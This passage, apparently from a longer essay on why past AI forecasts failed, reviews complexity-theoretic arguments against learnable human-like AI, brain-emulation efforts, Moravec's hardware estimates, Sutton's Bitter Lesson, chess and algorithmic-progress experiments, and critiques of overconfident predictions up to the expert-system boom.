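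They then connect Ingenia's task to a problem that theorists already consider hard. The solver can draw as many strings of *n* bits as needed, each labelled 0 or 1. The solver is guaranteed that either a short, fast program gets every label right or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss, and must decide which is true. In 2022, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara published a proof that telling these two very different cases apart is intractable.

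Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for learning human-like behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues apply it to the puzzle, using the strings as situations and the two labels as the only possible behaviours. They run the method several times, test each resulting program on fresh strings and keep the best. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, that rules out the second case, so the perfect program must exist. If no program beats a coin toss, there is almost certainly no perfect program, because if there were one, the method would very probably have found something better than chance. A fast learning method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, and since the puzzle has no fast solution, no such method can exist.

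Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, the length of the input. For *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps would take the same computer about 40 trillion years. Ingenia's task is NP-hard, and no known method makes any NP-hard problem tractable. Most theorists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. "Intractable" also describes only the worst case. Every method will be too slow on some inputs as they get longer, but many inputs may still be easy.

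Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only looks like a human mind. They say that existing systems fail even the low standard in the theorem. This is hard to believe of language models. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁴³ ten-word sequences, and hardly any of these would be a sensible answer to a given question, so a program that usually answers sensibly does far better than guessing. No test with questions of one length can refute a theorem about what happens as *n* grows, but the language models' success is a reason to check whether the theorem is about human behaviour at all.

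### Guerzhoy's reply

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks complexity is not a barrier in principle. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that the meaning of *D* changes during the argument. It is first the distribution of what people do in different situations, but in the proof it becomes any distribution from which a computer can draw examples quickly. Ingenia needs only a method that learns well from people, and such a method might fail on the puzzle's strings and labels, which need not resemble human behaviour.

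Guerzhoy tests the proof by applying it to photographs instead of human behaviour. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures that researchers use to train and test image recognition. Nothing the proof specifies about *D* excludes ImageNet, so the same reasoning would show that no one can train a program to classify its pictures. But a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. Van Rooij and colleagues have proved that some distributions are too hard to learn from, and Guerzhoy notes that theorists have known this since the 1980s.

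A hard general problem often has easy special cases. In the satisfiability problem, for example, a solver must decide whether a list of conditions such as "P or Q or not R" can all be true together. This is NP-hard in general but easy if no condition has more than two terms. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. Chess players make legal moves, and writers mostly produce grammatical sentences. Engineers can exploit such structure by building a preference for certain patterns, called an inductive bias, into the learner. The 2012 network looked for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which works well because an edge or an eye can appear anywhere.

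One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out almost any procedure, including the scrambling functions used in cryptography, which nobody could learn from inputs and outputs alone. Guerzhoy answers that people do such work with pen and paper. If the training data include the intermediate steps, or a computer program for the procedure, learning it may become much easier. If someone encrypts messages with a secret key and keeps the key out of the data, no learner can predict the result, but no human observer could either. To repair the proof, somebody would have to define human-like behaviour exactly and show that an important part of it is unlearnable. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like behaviour is learnable.

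Guerzhoy's reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem, while van Rooij and Guest have continued to rely on the theorem in later work. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from human origins. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened here or the common belief that NP-hard problems have no fast solutions is wrong. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that producing intelligence is intractable by any method. It is less effective against the theorem, which concerns learning from examples of behaviour. Evolution instead had billions of years and feedback from whether organisms survived.

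The theorem is about performance, because Ingenia's program only has to behave as people do, whatever happens inside it. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that very different mechanisms can do the same job. For example, many algorithms can sort a list, and a brain, a computer or a set of water pipes can carry them out. But in their proof, Ingenia has only examples of behaviour to work with. The proof does not cover an engineer who could examine the brain itself and would therefore have much more information.

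### Copying the brain

In July 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, told a TED conference in Oxford that it was possible to build a simulated human brain within ten years. He already led the Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 and aimed to simulate a rodent brain. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, with Markram among its leaders and a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade.

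The next year hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's management and its narrow aims. The project changed its leadership in 2015 and put more effort into databases and computing tools for other researchers. That year Markram and his colleagues published a simulation of a small piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion, nearly three million times as many. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023, four years after Markram's deadline, leaving detailed brain atlases and a shared research platform but no simulated human brain.

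The quarrels over management make it hard to say how much of this failure was due to the brain's complexity. Attempts to simulate a small worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, give clearer evidence. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists in Cambridge published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. A group called OpenWorm has been trying to simulate the animal since 2011. Several models can reproduce parts of its crawling, but none convincingly reproduces its behaviour as a whole.

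Lack of computing power cannot explain this, since the worm has only 302 neurons. The trouble is that the map shows which cells touch, but not whether one excites or inhibits another, or how strongly. Neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't directly connected to. In 2023, researchers at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and found that the map alone predicted the other neurons' responses poorly.

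A single cell can be complicated too. In 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem reported that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to accurately imitate a detailed computer model of one neuron from a rat's cortex. They trained networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the model cell would fire in response to many patterns of input. When they removed one type of receptor from the model cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. The idealised cells of McCulloch and Pitts are evidently a poor description of this neuron.

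A thinking machine would need several layers of units for every neuron in the brain only if thinking depended on everything a neuron does. Some interpretations of the study overlook this condition. Beniaguev and colleagues themselves replaced the cell's electrical and chemical mechanism with a trained network that only matched its output. Much simpler models may be enough for some purposes. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues put very simple model neurons into a wiring map of the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 cells, and correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming.

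The worm supports Landgrebe and Smith's view that living systems are hard to model, although its modellers mainly lack measurements, which they may yet obtain. The failure to model it is little evidence of what a machine built on other principles can do. A successful copy would be stronger evidence, because a working replica of a mechanism can do what the original does. If a faithful simulation of a human brain could think, it would refute Landgrebe and Smith's thesis and show that van Rooij and colleagues' obstacle can be avoided.

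Researchers now use "brain emulation" to mean a model that matches a brain's components and its internal causal processes at "a chosen level of biophysical detail", as *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* puts it. They do not try to measure all 10²⁶ particles, so Landgrebe and Smith's objection to an exact physical simulation does not apply directly. But researchers still have to find out which level is detailed enough.

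Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. The key findings in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) list a shortage of good experimental data as the main obstacle, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Nobody had yet recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain. The findings nevertheless describe faithful emulation of animals with under a million neurons, such as flies and bees, as increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade and for a few hundred million dollars. The forecasters also hope to attract talent to their field, so they have some reason to be encouraging.

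Larger brains cost far more to map. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. Imaging it would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Paying people to check the computer's tracing of the connections would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, so mapping it at the same cost per neuron would cost roughly $9 trillion to $26 trillion. Human checking accounts for nearly all of this cost, and better software could reduce it greatly. Even then, the map would not answer the questions about strength and chemistry that the worm's map left open.

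The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now expect human brain emulation to happen, probably in a few decades, which is more cautious than Markram's ten years. But nobody has yet shown, even for the worm, how much detail a working copy needs, so any date for the human brain is still largely a guess.

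## The view that the machines were too small

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing a brain does and concluded that AI researchers' computers were about a million times too weak. If he was right, early programs would have fallen far short even with better ideas, and the forecasters' main mistake was to think that the computers of their day were nearly powerful enough.

### Moravec's estimates

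*The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) compares AI to flight. An aircraft without enough power for its weight is "heartbreakingly difficult" to build, but with enough power even a shingle will fly, and designers can then learn aerodynamics from bad aeroplanes. Moravec thought AI researchers were trying to design the perfect wing first, spending years looking for efficient methods with no evidence that such methods existed.

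Moravec estimated the shortfall in computing power in two ways. The first was based on human vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated an image as a million points. He took the visual part of the brain to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells needed for one simple operation, such as sharpening edges, and assumed that the eye delivers ten images a second. On these assumptions, the visual system performs 10,000 whole-image operations a second (1,000 × 10). A PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to perform one, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million (10,000 × 160). Moravec reduced this to about 100,000 because a program can skip some operations on some parts of the picture. For the second estimate, he assumed 40 billion neurons that can each switch on or off a thousand times a second, and concluded that the whole nervous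 system had about as much computing power as a million PDP-10s.

Moravec expected the price of computing to fall 100-fold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that, so that by about 1986 a million dollars would buy computing power equal to a human brain's.

McCarthy, who ran the Stanford laboratory where Moravec was a student, disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He wrote that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough, and that existing ideas might fail even with a billion times the power. He added that a slow computer can do the same work over a longer time. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could perform all thousand operations on one picture in 160,000 seconds, or less than two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if brute force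 could solve vision, he should have been able to show it on a single picture. This objection is good if somebody already has the right program, but someone who has to try a thousand programs to find it would need five years of computing.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based a new estimate on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

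100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. His book *Mind Children* (1988) had used the same figure for the retina but multiplied it by only ten thousand, as *The Universal Robot* also reports. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he explains that he had at first compared numbers of neurons, and switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

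| Estimate | Instructions per second to match a brain | When that power would be available |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 1 trillion (a million PDP-10s at roughly 1 MIPS each) | About 1986 for $1 million |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | Before 2010 for $10 million, by 2030 for $1,000 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | In the 2020s for about $1,000 |

The requirement rose about tenfold with each estimate. The predicted date for a cheap computer that could meet it barely moved between 1988 and 1998, because prices had begun to fall faster. The last forecast has held up well on hardware. In 2022 a $1,600 graphics card could do about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, although these are not quite the same as a general-purpose computer's instructions.

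The estimate of what a brain needs is much less certain. Moravec gave the retina's area as less than a square centimetre, but anatomists put it at about eleven. With the larger area, the brain is only a few thousand times as large as the retina, and his method gives a few million MIPS. In a published exchange about the article, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat and highly specialised, so it may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. Sandberg's own rough count, based on signals between groups of cells in the cortex, came to 10 billion MIPS. The two figures differ by a factor of several thousand, or about twelve years of hardware progress at one doubling a year.

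Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each one, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess. This is a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a tenth or a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

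He also attributed the slow progress since the 1950s to a lack of computing power. From 1960 to 1990, computers became about 100,000 times as powerful, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. AI laboratories had started with some of the largest computers in the world, but as money became scarcer and the number of groups grew, they bought cheaper machines of about the same speed. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer vans across the country. Brooks (2001) gives a similar history in *The relationship between matter and life*. In the late 1970s a vision program took ten minutes to find the edges in one image, but by 2001 programs could follow several moving objects at 30 images a second.

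The timing fits, but the economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER*, doubted that Moravec's examples were representative. They came from areas such as chess and speech, which many researchers had avoided because work in those areas obviously needed fast machines. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought their programs lacked knowledge, and a faster computer would not necessarily help with that. Moravec answered that human intuition requires both enormous computing power and enormous knowledge.

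Hanson also asked whether sponsors should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. In Moravec's example, 1,000 researchers with ordinary machines would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with the same total budget would have that much power in year 14, but he doubted that they could make all the necessary discoveries by then. He thus accepted that the field also needed a lot of trial and error. Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher in the same exchange, pointed to Japan's plan for intelligent computers, which had promised many logical inferences per second and produced little.

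### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that can use more and more computation, such as search and learning, eventually beat methods built on people's knowledge of a subject. Researchers keep choosing human knowledge because it helps within the few years of a typical project, when computers do not improve much. Over a longer period, computing becomes vastly cheaper and the built-in knowledge gets in the way.

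Sutton also concluded that the contents of minds are endlessly complex. He thought researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects or other people, and build in only methods that let a machine discover such things for itself. Dreyfus could have agreed with much of this, but he concluded that digital computers would fail, while Sutton thought they should do the discovering.

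Sutton gives four examples. In chess, deep search defeated Kasparov while most researchers were working on programs that used human understanding of the game. Sutton says the same happened in Go two decades later, with learning added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, researchers had programmed computers to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but trained networks later did much better without such instructions.

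These examples are less clear-cut than Sutton suggests. Grandmasters helped Deep Blue's programmers tune how it scored chess positions. Harpy, the program that met the sponsor's targets in the speech contest of the 1970s, searched a network that people had built from their knowledge of words and sounds. Brooks replied to Sutton in 2019 that people had also designed vision networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton mentions this exception himself, so the disagreement is mainly about how much built-in knowledge is too much.

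Sutton's lesson is also narrower than Moravec's claim, because it applies only to methods that can use extra computing power. A faster computer would not have written Cyc's rules, for example. Sutton therefore combines the arguments about hardware and formalisms, since he holds that researchers needed both better machines and methods that improve when the machines do.

Sutton has been more doubtful than the many people who cite large language models as the best confirmation of the Bitter Lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that the models use massive computation but said they also incorporate a great deal of human knowledge through the text they learn from. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models one more example of his lesson. If both their success and their being overtaken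 would count as confirmation, the lesson is hard to test until somebody says which methods count as general.

### Faster machines and better programs in chess

Chess is the best field for separating the effects of hardware from those of ideas, because ratings measure playing strength and old programs still run. Brooks argues that the essential ideas behind Deep Blue were already present in MacHack, the Greenblatt program that beat Dreyfus. By his figures, MacHack processed a few thousand moves a second and Deep Blue 200 million. With the pruning that both programs used, that speedup lets a program search roughly six steps deeper. The MacHack figure may be too high, since at Moravec's 16,000 instructions per position, a 1 MIPS computer examines only about 60 positions a second, in which case hardware improved even more.

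Most of the increase in speed came late. *Chess*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, reports that Deep Blue's forerunner searched 50,000 positions a second in 1985. The figure rose to 2 million in 1989 and 100 million in 1996, when Kasparov won the first match against Deep Blue. By the 1997 match the machine was twice as fast, but IBM had also improved the way it evaluated positions. Nobody held the program fixed while the hardware changed, so these figures cannot show how much of Deep Blue's success was due to speed.

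In 2020 a blogger who writes as hippke tried to find out what better programs contribute to strength at chess. For *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke had Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, play about 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and older programs. The experiment held Stockfish's memory fixed and varied only the number of positions it could examine. Stockfish played at Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, about the speed of a good home computer from 1994. On such a computer it would have examined only a few thousand positions a second, and Deep Blue needed tens of thousands of times as many.

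The gain is smaller in comparison with other programs for home computers. hippke estimates that newer methods are worth 100 to 1,000 times the computing power, or slightly more than ten years. Nobody ran the program on a real 1994 machine, and *Measuring hardware overhang* includes a comment by hippke that the test used a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on such computers at the time. The result still counts against the idea that a given ability needs a fixed amount of hardware. It also shows that the choice of method can depend on the machine. Programs that judge positions with a neural network do worse than Stockfish 8 on slow computers, although they can beat programs of its kind on fast ones.

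In a second experiment, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. The old version needed 32 times as much computation to play as well as the new one, while a good computer became 8 times as fast over those eight years. Better programming was therefore equivalent to five doublings of speed, and better hardware to three. By comparing ratings instead, hippke attributes 30 to 50 per cent of the progress to hardware and the rest to programming. These results come from fast games between versions of one program. An attempt to measure progress since the 1990s failed because the new Stockfish won all 1,000 games against a program from that decade, leaving no way to measure the gap.

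Simon would probably have missed the deadline in his chess forecast even if he had known how to write the program. The fastest computer in 1967 ran at roughly 3 MIPS. If a program as good as Stockfish needs 68 MIPS to play at world champion level, as these experiments suggest, that computer was about twenty times too slow, even with methods that nobody would have for decades. Comparisons between such different computers are rough, and a still better program might need less.

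### A neural network from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a neural network with about 1,000 units and 9,760 adjustable connection strengths to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Training on 7,291 small images took three days on a workstation, and the network then misread 5 per cent of about 2,000 new ones. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network and trained it on a laptop in 90 seconds. The original images had apparently been lost, so he made similar ones from a later collection.

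Karpathy then kept the network almost the same size and added methods developed since 1989. He changed how training scored wrong answers and adjusted the connections, shifted the images slightly to create more variety, and randomly switched off some units during training to keep the network from memorising its examples. Separately, he tried the old methods with about seven times as many images.

| Version | Errors on 2,007 test images | Error rate |
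|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 82 | 4.09% |
| Newer methods, same number of images | 32 | 1.59% |
| Old methods, 50,000 images | 54 | 2.74% |
| Newer methods, 50,000 images | 24 | 1.25% |

On this small task, newer methods removed about 60 per cent of the errors and more data removed about a third. Someone in 1989 who knew the methods of 2022 could therefore have improved the network a lot without a faster computer, though training would have taken almost twelve days. Karpathy seems to have watched the test results while choosing his changes, so the true gain may be slightly smaller.

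Karpathy had nearly run out of easy improvements, and he thought that going much further would take a larger network, which in 1989 would also have required a better computer. He did not measure how a larger network would perform. A vision network of 2022 could have a million times as many connection strengths as the one he tested. He also noted that many of the inventions he left out matter only in networks far larger than that one.

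### How far algorithmic progress depends on scale

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a new method needs to reach the same result as an old one. In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. If researchers could have achieved that gain on any machine, it would be strong evidence that a lack of ideas was the main obstacle.

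For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), researchers trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period to find out where the gain came from. Those inventions accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and the researchers estimated from published results that the inventions they had not tested added less than another tenfold. Together these explain less than a 100-fold gain, which leaves a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

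To look for the rest, they varied the amount of computation. They compared LSTMs, networks that read a text one word after another, with transformers, the design behind today's language models. The transformers' advantage grew with scale. Suppose the old method's error shrinks in proportion to *C*⁻ᵃ as computation *C* increases, and the new method's in proportion to *C*⁻ᵇ, where *b* is larger than *a*. To match the new method, the old one needs *C*^(*b*/*a*) units of computation, so the new method is more efficient by a factor of

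*C*^(*b*/*a* − 1)

If *b* were 1.2 times *a*, the factor would be 10 with 100,000 units of computation and 1,000 with a million billion. An invention that looked modest on a small machine would therefore look revolutionary on a large one. When the researchers included such effects, they could account for most of the 22,000-fold gain, though they had to extrapolate beyond the sizes they tested.

This makes it hard to say how much of the progress came from hardware and how much from ideas. Many other inventions showed little such effect, so not every good idea needs a large computer. But someone who tried a transformer on a computer from 1995 might have seen only a small improvement and reasonably abandoned the idea.

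### What hardware can and cannot date

If hardware had been the only obstacle, forecasters should have been able to date human-level AI correctly by extrapolating hardware growth. High prices alone were enough to make Moravec's 1976 forecast fail. By his own later figures, a million dollars bought only about 100 MIPS in the mid-1980s, not the roughly one million MIPS he had expected. But in 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed 100 trillion operations a second, his highest estimate for the brain, and nobody could make it think like a person. More than twenty years later, people still argue about whether any system has reached human level.

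Moravec expected intelligence to appear some time after the first large enough computer. He wrote in 1998 that supercomputers were too valuable to use for AI, which would have to wait until computers that powerful were cheap. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines with 100 trillion instructions a second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about two decades after he thought such machines would be cheap. His calculation from the retina does not give the length of that delay.

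The calculation also covers only the computation needed to run a finished mind. At 100 trillion operations a second, a brain performs about 10²³ operations in thirty years. Training GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by outside estimates, or 200 times as many. Moravec foresaw that manufacturers would train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside them, but his dates are for the computers inside the robots.

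Defenders of the hardware view can reply that researchers could not have discovered the right methods before they had machines to try them on. Moravec argued in 1976 that more computing power would let researchers compare impractical schemes by experiment. At three days per run, one workstation could train LeCun's network about 120 times in a year, while Karpathy's laptop could do so about 350,000 times. LeCun (2019) writes in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software tools have greatly influenced progress in neural networks. A 1994 computer might have been able to run Stockfish, but its developers found many of its improvements by testing individual changes over tens of thousands of games each, played on volunteers' computers.

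This reply explains why methods tend to arrive after the hardware they need, but it gives no estimate of the delay, so people can use it to excuse almost any missed date. Hardware determines at most the earliest possible date, and even that depends on the method. Playing chess at Kasparov's level took the equivalent of 3 million MIPS in 1997, but would have taken 68 MIPS with the methods of 2016.

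## The view that the forecasters and their incentives were at fault

Some critics blame the forecasters themselves, because many of them named a year when they could reasonably have declined to. Nobody in 1957 or 1976 knew which methods would work or how much computing those methods would need. The forecasters drew bad conclusions from early successes and often stood to gain money or attention by predicting that success was near.

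### The first-step fallacy

Bar-Hillel, who had warned translation researchers about the last fifth of their work, later extended the warning to AI. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), he called the mistake "the fallacy of the first step". He argued that getting from doing something badly to doing it well is usually much harder than getting to the point of doing it badly. But people who see a computer do something new, even badly, tend to assume that doing it well is only a matter of time.

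The second distance can be so long because errors compound over the steps of a task. Suppose a task has twenty steps and a program gets each step right 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes the whole task only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). To complete it 95 per cent of the time, the program has to get each step right 99.74 per cent of the time. Its programmers must therefore remove about nineteen of every twenty errors, and the later ones will probably be harder to remove than the first.

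At a conference in October 1967, Bar-Hillel planned to give the example that a computer may play the first six or seven moves of a chess game well and the rest badly. The day before his talk, Papert told the audience that Greenblatt's program played like a talented person with at least two years' experience, and Bar-Hillel conceded that he had apparently been wrong. He later went to MIT and played the program. It answered his first moves within about a second, always with a standard reply from the chess books. On the tenth move he deliberately played something the experts would not recommend. The computer calculated for a minute and a half and then made such a bad mistake that he was clearly going to win.

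He had learned almost nothing from the opening about how well the program could choose a move without the books. This was only one game, though, and the same program had beaten Dreyfus. Chess is also a poor example of the fallacy, because programs kept improving until one beat the world champion thirty years later. Greenblatt's program was therefore an early step towards that goal.

Dreyfus adopted Bar-Hillel's idea and called it the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart said that calling early programs progress towards AI was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell repeats the comparison in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), a paper on overconfident forecasts. The comparison is persuasive because everyone knows that trees do not reach the moon, but nobody knew how far heuristic search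 or neural networks would get. An early success was therefore only weak evidence of further success, and calling the inference a fallacy was no evidence that the methods would fail.

### Wishful names

Drew McDermott, who later warned of an AI winter, complained in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) about the names that researchers gave to parts of their programs. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program is supposed to show, and is the person most likely to be misled. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it carried out some part of understanding.

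For example, suppose a routine turns "John gave Mary a book" into GIVE(JOHN, MARY, BOOK) and can then answer the question "Who gave Mary a book?" If the routine is named UNDERSTAND, a visitor will probably assume that the program could also say who has the book now. The visitor would have to ask if the routine were named G0034, and might then learn that the program has no rule connecting giving with having. McDermott's own example was the General Problem Solver, whose name had caused a lot of excitement about what he considered a rather limited puzzle-solving program.

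Mitchell thinks researchers now make the same mistake when they name tests. In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, each question comes with a paragraph that contains the answer, and the program only has to pick out the right words. When programs scored higher than people, headlines said that computers were better at reading. But in 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one misleading sentence to each paragraph, and the average score of sixteen programs fell from 75 to 36 per cent. Many of the programs had evidently been searching for phrases that resembled the question.

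*Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, a 2021 forum post, accepts that such language misleads the public but doubts that it does much harm among researchers, who can easily replace "AlphaGo's goal" with a more exact phrase. McDermott would have disagreed, since he thought researchers fooled themselves first. A flattering name can also become accurate later. Current language models answer questions on almost any subject without being given a paragraph to search, so someone who took the test's name as a forecast would have been right within a few years.

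### Mitchell's other fallacies

Mitchell lists wishful names as one of four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. Another is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, which is the first-step fallacy again. Her examples include Deep Blue, hailed as the first step of an AI revolution, and the language model GPT-3, described as a step towards general intelligence. The reviewer replies that narrow methods do carry over to some extent. Within four years, DeepMind went from AlphaGo, which played only Go, to MuZero, which also learned chess and many video games. Deep Blue had no comparable successors, but GPT-3 already handled a wide range of tasks and its successors handle many more, so GPT-3 is now a weak example for Mitchell.

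Mitchell also objects to the assumption that what is easy for people will be easy for machines. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought, "either now or in the near future". Mitchell replies that people are unaware of how much goes on in that second. The reviewer agrees but thinks that researchers had learned this lesson long before 2021, so the assumption explains the failures of early vision research better than it predicts new ones. Mitchell's own list of the hardest tasks for machines included conversation and walking along a crowded pavement. Machines now converse fluently, so the effort a task takes people is a poor guide to whether it will be easy or hard for machines.

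The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell's example is the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said that understanding documents at a human level would probably take trillions of connections, as in the brain, while the largest networks had only billions. He was sure that "the hardware people will fix that". Mitchell cites evidence that human concepts depend on having a body, and doubts that anyone can separate intelligence from emotion and social life. The reviewer answers that even if the body did 100 times as much computing as the brain, machines would just need to be 100 times as powerful, which would delay human-level AI but not prevent it. A commenter on the review makes a better case for bodies, arguing that a child who pushes a block and then leaves it alone can compare the two results, and that thousands of such comparisons teach cause and effect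 more clearly than watching videos. But the commenter adds that a machine could make these comparisons in a simulation or with a robot, so it would not need a human body.

Brooks's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017) gives a longer list of errors. Much of it overlaps with Mitchell's, but it adds an example of bad extrapolation. Between 2002 and 2007, the storage on an iPod costing up to $400 grew from 10 to 160 gigabytes, figures Brooks had used to impress sponsors. If storage had kept doubling every year, an iPod in 2017 would have held about 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone of that year held 256. Manufacturers could have added more, but hardly anyone needed it once a device could hold a whole music collection.

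Brooks also warned against judging a machine's competence from a single performance. A person who recognizes a game of Frisbee in a photograph can also answer questions such as whether a Frisbee is edible, but he correctly noted that the image labelling programs of 2017 could not. He described the success of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as an isolated event that gave no reason to expect steady further gains. The gains continued, and current models can answer all his Frisbee questions.

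### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

People with nothing to gain from a prediction should make errors of reasoning about as often as anyone else. What researchers say about the future may also depend on who is listening. Mitchell quotes a 1961 film in which Shannon said he confidently expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. Yet on a panel of specialists that same year, he shared Pierce's doubts. He may have had a less intelligent robot in mind, so the two statements do not quite contradict each other. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that in the days when funding was scarce, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

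By then funding was becoming plentiful, mainly because of expert systems. The best known was R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (a different McDermott) wrote for the Digital Equipment Corporation. It went into service in 1980. Digital built its computers to order from a large catalogue of parts, and salespeople often left out parts that were needed. R1 checked each order with if-then rules. For example, if an order included a disk drive but no free controller to run it, a rule added a controller. Another rule then found a place for it in a cabinet, and so on until the computer was complete. R1 hardly ever had to undo a step and try another, so it largely avoided the combinatorial explosion.

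This task suited hand-written rules unusually well because the catalogue was finite, Digital's technicians knew which parts fitted together, and the factory soon noticed mistakes. A textbook that Muehlhauser quotes estimates that R1 was saving the company $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988 and 500 in development, and saved an estimated $10 million a year. If all of that came from the 100 systems in use, they saved an average of $100,000 each, far less than R1. In the same years the AI industry grew from a few million dollars to billions.

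In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented a ten-year plan for a "fifth generation" of computers at a conference in Tokyo. The planners wanted machines that could converse, interpret pictures and translate with a vocabulary of 100,000 words at 90 per cent accuracy, leaving the rest to people. They based the project on logic. A programmer would state facts and rules, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent", and the computer would draw the conclusions. It was to make between 100 million and a billion such inferences a second, at least a thousand times as many as existing machines. But if ten rules apply at each step of a search, each further step multiplies the work by ten, so a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time.

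In 1983 Feigenbaum and McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned Americans that Japan might take the lead in computing. Feigenbaum had co-founded two companies that sold expert systems, so he stood to profit if readers believed him. A sceptical article in The New York Review of Books said that one of the claims behind the excitement amounted to the discovery that a computer meant to diagnose diseases "had better know about diseases". Governments were more impressed. Britain restored much of the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report, and the American military's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about a billion dollars over ten years on projects including a driverless vehicle.

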